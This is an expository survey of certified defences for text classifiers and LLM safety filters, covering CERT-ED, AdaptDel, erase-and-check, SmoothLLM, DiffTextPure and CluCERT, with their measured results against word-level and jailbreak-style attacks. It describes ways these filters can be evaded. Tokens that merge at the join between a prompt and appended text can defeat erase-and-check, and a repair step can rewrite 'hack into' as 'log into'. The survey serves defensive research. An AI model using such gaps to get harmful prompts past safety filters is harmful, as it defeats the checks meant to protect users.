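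To compare radii with different meanings, Huang and colleagues also count the texts in each certified set. At the same certified accuracy on SatNews, CERT-ED's set was up to 10¹⁰ times as large as RanMASK's. One additional word edit multiplies the number of texts by roughly ten million, so this factor corresponds to only between one and two more edits. The count also assumes a vocabulary of 50,265 words, but the certificate covers any string without white space as a replacement word, and there are infinitely many such strings.

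They also attacked the systems directly, with 1,000 texts per dataset and without restricting the attacks to the certified radius. One attack, DeepWordBug, alters letters within words. It reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB to 30.0%, RanMASK's to 45.9% and CERT-ED's to 49.9%. Smoothing helped, but an attacker who can misspell many words still often succeeds.

Masking did better than deletion against some attacks that insert words. On AG-News, an attack called Clare left RanMASK with 77.3% accuracy and CERT-ED with 67.9%, although only CERT-ED has a certificate for insertions. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the limits they placed on the attack, which tried an average of 8,891 inputs against CERT-ED but 4,253 against the slower RanMASK. On SatNews, Clare ran out of time on every text for both methods, so their scores of 93.2% and 91.2% don't measure robustness to it.

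### The dispute over Text-CRS

Before CERT-ED, Text-CRS (Zhang et al., 2024) claimed certificates for substituting, inserting, deleting and reordering words. Huang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they consider its certificates vacuous (an edit radius of zero) for texts of more than two words.

As its paper describes it, Text-CRS stores a text as an array of n word vectors and fills any unused rows with padding. It represents a deletion by turning the word's row into padding and moving that row to the end. A certificate limits the total distance that rows may move. If someone deletes "the" from a four-row array holding "the film was great", three words move up by one row and the padding moves down by three, for a total distance of 6. In general, deleting the first word of a full array moves rows a total distance of 2(n − 1). Text-CRS can certify a distance of at most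 n, even when the vote is unanimous, so its certificate cannot cover this deletion when n is above 2.

The calculation is correct for a text that fills the array, but it may not hold for shorter texts. In an array of 256 rows, deleting the first word of a 100-word text moves the padding only to row 100, for a total distance of 198, which is below 256. If the random reordering includes the padding rows, as the description implies, a nearly unanimous vote could certify this deletion. A deletion near the end of a text also moves few rows.

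For insertions, Huang and colleagues have a second argument that doesn't depend on reordering. An inserted word replaces a padding vector, so the certificate has to cover the distance between the two vectors. The radii that Zhang and colleagues report are smaller than the largest distance between two word vectors, so they can't cover every possible inserted word, whatever the length of the text. *AdaptDel* repeats the criticism more mildly, saying that such methods "typically" fail to cover edit distance, but the same four people wrote both papers, so this isn't an independent check.

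### Adapting the deletion rate to the length

A fixed rate suits some texts better than others. With p = 0.9, a 400-word review keeps about 40 words, which may be more than the classifier needs, while a 20-word review keeps two. *AdaptDel* raises the rate for long texts:

ψ(n) = max( p_min, 1 − k/n ),

where n is the number of words, p_min is the lowest permitted rate, and k is the average number of words that remain in a long text. For Yelp, a collection of customer reviews with an average of 134 words, a minimum rate of 0.9 gives k = 13. The rate for a 400-word review is then 96.75%, and the ceiling for substitutions rises from 6 to 20.

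Insertions and deletions complicate the proof because they change the text's length and therefore the deletion rate. Even if the program deletes an inserted word, the probability of the remaining copy is slightly different from before. Huang and colleagues find a lower bound for the top score by assuming that the copies supporting the top label are those whose probability falls most. They then check every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to a given number of edits, and increase that number until the bounds no longer guarantee the label. These checks need no further runs of the base classifier, so each text still takes 5,000 runs.

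A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and uses the training data to find the best number of words to keep in each group. In tests on Yelp, Spam-assassin, IMDB and LUN, the mean certified radius rose by more than 50% on average. The median number of texts in the certified set grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, equivalent to about four additional word edits.

The gains were smaller on Yelp, where the task is to predict a rating from one to five stars.

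| Method on Yelp | Accuracy | Mean certified radius in words |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 69.25% | none |
| RanMASK, 90% | 57.15% | 0.61 |
| CERT-ED, 90% | 58.57% | 0.75 |
| AdaptDel, minimum rate 90% | 56.98% | 0.99 |
| AdaptDel+ | 56.22% | 0.77 |

AdaptDel increased the mean radius by about a third compared with CERT-ED, and AdaptDel+ increased it by only 3%. All four smoothed classifiers lost at least ten percentage points of accuracy. Reviews with neighbouring star ratings can differ by a few words of praise or complaint, and random deletion often removes those words. The mean radius is below one word, so the average Yelp review has no guarantee against even a single split word.

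## Certificates for prompts to large language models

A large language model replies to a prompt with free text instead of a label, and two different replies can be equally good, so a guarantee needs a narrower property to hold constant. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) considers three options: the label that a safety filter gives to the prompt, the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to the request, and the probability that a judge finds the whole reply harmless. It certifies only the filter's label, because a harmful reply can begin without agreeing to the request and most practical judges aren't accurate enough.

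### Erase-and-check

A filter is a text classifier with two labels, harmful and safe. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, give a certificate for harmful prompts to which someone has added text. Their method, erase-and-check, works with any filter. If attackers can add text only at the end, it has three steps:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
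2. Erase the last token and run the filter on the remainder, then do the same for the last two tokens, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any of these texts.

If someone appends up to d tokens to a prompt that the filter flags, one of the erasures removes exactly those tokens and restores the flagged prompt. The method therefore detects attacked prompts at least as often as the filter detects the unaltered ones. The proof does not require bounds on the network, and the guarantee is measured in added tokens.

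With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified accuracy was 92% on 520 harmful requests. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, it was 100% on 120 test requests, though the miss rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 2.5%, at 95% confidence. Both accuracies hold for every d, but a larger d requires checking more texts, which creates more chances of a false alarm.

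The certificate doesn't cover safe prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would have a certified accuracy of 100%. With d = 20, the method labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, whose training data included partly erased safe prompts. The false alarm rates, 3% and 2%, were much lower than the 19% expected from 21 independent checks that each had a 1% chance of a false alarm.

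Two other versions allow additions elsewhere in the prompt. The table gives the number of texts to check for a 20-token prompt with d = 6.

| Where attackers can add tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 |
| Anywhere, in separate pieces | 60,460 |

For additions in separate pieces, DistilBERT averaged 4.59 seconds per safe prompt with d = 4 and 28.11 seconds with d = 6. For a single block, it took 0.30 seconds even with d = 30.

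### When tokens merge at the join

Kumar and colleagues define both the prompt and the added text as token sequences, and their proof is correct for such sequences. If someone submits a string instead, the tokenizer processes the prompt and the addition together. For a prompt s and an added string t, the proof for additions at the end then requires

T(st) = T(s) followed by T(t).

Tokenizing the joined string must give the same tokens as tokenizing each part and joining the results. The toy tokenizer breaks this condition because it encodes "gr", "eat" and "great" as one token each. Suppose a filter flags "gr", and someone appends "eat". Erase-and-check runs the filter on "great" and on the empty text, but never on "gr", so the guarantee fails for any d.

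The paper addresses a related case, in which the added tokens split one of the prompt's own tokens. The filter converts tokens back to text before it checks them, so erasure only has to restore the original string. If someone inserts an x into "great" after "gr", the toy tokenizer returns gr, x, eat. Erasing the x leaves gr and eat, which convert back to "great". But erasure doesn't help if the added characters merge with the original ones into one token. Inserting an e into "grat" produces the single token "great", and erasing whole tokens can't restore "grat".

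The gap exists only where a token can cross the join between the prompt and the added text. With BERT's pre-tokenizer, for example, an addition that begins with a space can't merge with the prompt. Kumar and colleagues' example of an attacked prompt has a full stop and a space at the join.

The filter may also flag a text that is only close to the original. In a faster variant without a certificate, Kumar and colleagues checked a random 30% of the remainders and still detected more than 90% of attacked prompts. The exact original was among the checked texts only about 30% of the time, so most detections must have come from other remainders. Merged tokens may therefore cause few misses in practice, but the proof doesn't cover them.

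Erasing characters instead of tokens solves this problem. If t has at most d characters, one of the erasures restores s exactly, however the tokenizer splits the text. The erasing must come before normalization, because NFC merges an accent appended to "cafe" into the last letter, and erasing that letter leaves "caf".

Erasing characters instead of tokens requires more checks. At an average of roughly four characters per English token, covering 20 added tokens takes about 81 checks instead of 21. For one block anywhere in the prompt, the number of checks grows about sixteenfold, because both the prompt and the block are four times as long in characters. The method becomes impractical for scattered additions, because there are about 300 million ways to erase six characters from an 80-character prompt.

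If the boundary between two parts of a prompt is known, a system can also tokenize the parts separately so that no token crosses it. For example, an application can do this when it adds a retrieved document to a user's question. It can't do this for an addition inside the user's own text, because the start of that addition is unknown.

If the method erased one character at any position, it would cover two of the six example edits, the split and the invisible edit, because each adds one character. The re-cut has no effect on a filter that reads text. Erasing can't undo the typo, the look-alike or the synonym, because they replace characters. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the prompt itself to future work.

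### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM, a 2023 defence by Robey, Wong and colleagues, makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each. It sends the copies to the language model and returns a reply that agrees with the majority on whether to refuse. The noise acts on characters before tokenization, so the method requires no assumption about how tokens join.

SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an attack is "k-unstable", meaning it fails once at least k characters of the text the attacker added have changed. The proof uses k to calculate the probability that the attack fails on most copies of the prompt. Suppose the added text makes up half of a 200-character prompt, and SmoothLLM changes 20 characters in each copy. At least five of the changes fall in the added text in 99.6% of copies, but at least 15 do so in only 1.6%. The guarantee is therefore strong if k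 is 5 and almost worthless if k is 15.

Robey and colleagues reported success rates below 1% for the attacks they tested. But k is a property of the attack, and a defender can't measure it for attacks nobody has seen yet. The result is the probability that the defense succeeds against a certain type of attack, not a certificate.

### DiffTextPure

DiffTextPure, the method of Chen and colleagues, gives a certificate. It alters each token with probability β, either masking it or replacing it with a random token. A language model then repairs the text, and a filter scores the result from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). The system flags the prompt if the average score p over all random copies is at least a threshold τ.

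With masking, the argument for random deletion applies again: replacing r tokens can lower the average score by at most 1 − β^r. Because the score has to stay above a threshold instead of beating a second label, the certified radius is

r = ln(1 − p + τ) / ln β, rounded down.

For token replacements, Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1, so a radius of 2 requires a threshold of 0.01 or less, even if the filter gives every copy the highest score. Such a low threshold is practical only if the filter rarely flags harmless text. They used instructions that produced no false alarms on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary requests.

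The table shows the average certified radius in tokens on harmful requests, for four language models used as filters.

| Filter | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

The requests are short, which limits how large these radii can be. Chen and colleagues estimate that replacing about three words can change the meaning of an average request, which puts the ceiling at 2.12. They also prove that random replacement gives at least as large a radius as masking if the average score is the same. The two Llama models still have smaller radii with replacement, presumably because they gave the copies with replaced words lower scores than the masked copies.

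The repair step can lower the score too. In one example, it changed "hack into" to "log into" in a request about a corporate network. This change is useful if a language model will answer the prompt, but it hides the harmful request from a filter.

To handle text added at the end of a request, they pad each request with 50 arbitrary tokens, so that added text counts as replacing padding. They leave the first k tokens unaltered and randomize the rest. With β = 0.25 and Llama 3, the average certified length was 6.57 tokens with masking and 6.41 with random replacement, compared with the 20 tokens added in their own test attack. Raising β to 0.5 increased the lengths to 12.35 and 11.47. At β = 1 the certified length can be infinite, because the filter receives no information about the text after the first k tokens. An infinite certificate is undesirable because added words can change the meaning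 of a request.

Because the radius is a Hamming distance over tokens, it covers a synonym only if both words have the same number of tokens and that number is within the radius. The typo "grwat" adds three tokens in the toy tokenizer and shifts every token after it, so a radius of 2 doesn't cover it in the middle of a prompt. If the added text merges with the last token of the request, the merge is less harmful here than in erase-and-check, because that token counts as one more replacement, provided it isn't among the first k.

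Chen and colleagues also attacked the complete systems. They found that earlier tests had overestimated other defences because they tokenized the text differently when searching for an attack than when the model replied. With consistent tokenization, four other defences stopped at most 2% of the attacks, while DiffTextPure stopped 80% to 88%. The random noise also makes the search harder, so a better attack might lower these figures.

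### CluCERT

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a classifier and measures the radius in replaced words. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The program then hides a random selection of these words and fills the gaps with synonyms. It repeats this to make 1,000 copies, groups them by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes a vote.

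If n is the length of the shortened text, s is the number of words kept in each copy, and r is the number of words an attacker replaces, then the probability that a copy keeps at least one replaced word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − r, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The certificate requires the top label to lead by more than 2γΔ. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, limits how often such copies of the original and altered texts receive different labels.

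The table compares the average radius with those of two earlier methods, RanMASK and SelfDenoise. SelfDenoise fills masked positions with a language model. All three methods used GPT-3.5 and the same shortening step. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and GSM8K contains math word problems.

| Method | SST-2 | AG-News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
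| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

There is reason to doubt that CluCERT's radii are guarantees. The proof assumes that if CluCERT hides every word the attacker replaced and then fills the gaps, the copies of the original and altered texts are identical. This would be true if the words filling the gaps depended only on the remaining words, but CluCERT looks up synonyms of the hidden words in WordNet, a database of English words. If an attacker replaces "great" with "terrible", the original's copy might contain "excellent" and the altered text's copy "awful".

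Without further evidence, the only safe value for γ is 1. Wang and colleagues instead use the top label's score, assuming that the label is roughly independent of whether a copy contains an altered position. For a text of 20 words, with two words kept in each copy and label scores of 0.8 and 0.2, the certified radius is 3 words with γ = 1 and 4 with γ = 0.8. The independence assumption is least plausible when an attacker chooses the words that matter most to the classifier.

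The radius also applies to the shortened text. Replacing one word in the original can change which words the language model selects as important, and the new selection may differ in more positions than the radius allows. Keeping only the largest group raises a similar problem, because an altered text may have a different largest group.

The method seems to help against real attacks. On AG-News, with Vicuna as the classifier, the misspelling attack DeepWordBug succeeded against the method in 26.9% of cases, compared with 42.6% against RanMASK and 30.9% against SelfDenoise.

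### Guarantees for random changes

Many changes to prompts are accidental, such as typing errors or invisible characters copied from a web page. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) certifies how often a model answers correctly when such changes are random. The certificates apply to a probability distribution over changes and have no radius. One set of tests uses invisible characters, markup and keyboard typos, and another uses different prompt layouts.

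The certificate for a single prompt compares the model's margin, or how far the correct answer is ahead of its closest competitor, with the average shift in that margin under random changes. If the margin is large enough to cover this shift plus an allowance for its variation, the answer is correct with probability at least 1 − φ. With φ set to 0.1, as in the paper, a prompt could have a certificate even if 8% of its random variants led to wrong answers, and an attacker would need to find only one of those.

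A second certificate covers new prompts from the same source. If s of m sample prompts have individual certificates, the probability of a correct answer to a new, randomly altered prompt is at least

(1 − φ) × ( s/m − √( ln(2/ψ) / (2m) ) ),

or zero if this is negative. The bound holds with confidence 1 − ψ, and they set ψ to 0.05. For each task they set aside 30 prompts for this calculation, so the guarantee can't exceed 68% even if all 30 have certificates.

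Zhou and colleagues found that random changes often shift a model's scores in a consistent direction. They estimate this shift from examples and subtract it, without retraining the whole model. The table shows the average results for invisible characters, markup and typos before and after this correction.

| Model | Prompts with a certificate | Guarantee for new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.7% → 29.5% | 9.2% → 15.8% |
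| Olmo 3 7B | 8.8% → 13.5% | 3.0% → 4.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 32.4% → 63.8% | 19.0% → 42.8% |

The Qwen averages cover only three tasks, compared with six for Llama and seven for Olmo. The correction also reduced accuracy on unaltered prompts, by an average of 16.4% for Llama, 12.8% for Olmo and 1.1% for Qwen.

Tokenization needs no separate treatment here, because the random changes act on the text and the measured shifts already include their effect on the tokens. But the guarantee depends on how often each kind of change occurs. If the deployed system receives more invisible characters per prompt than the test data contained, the probabilities no longer apply.
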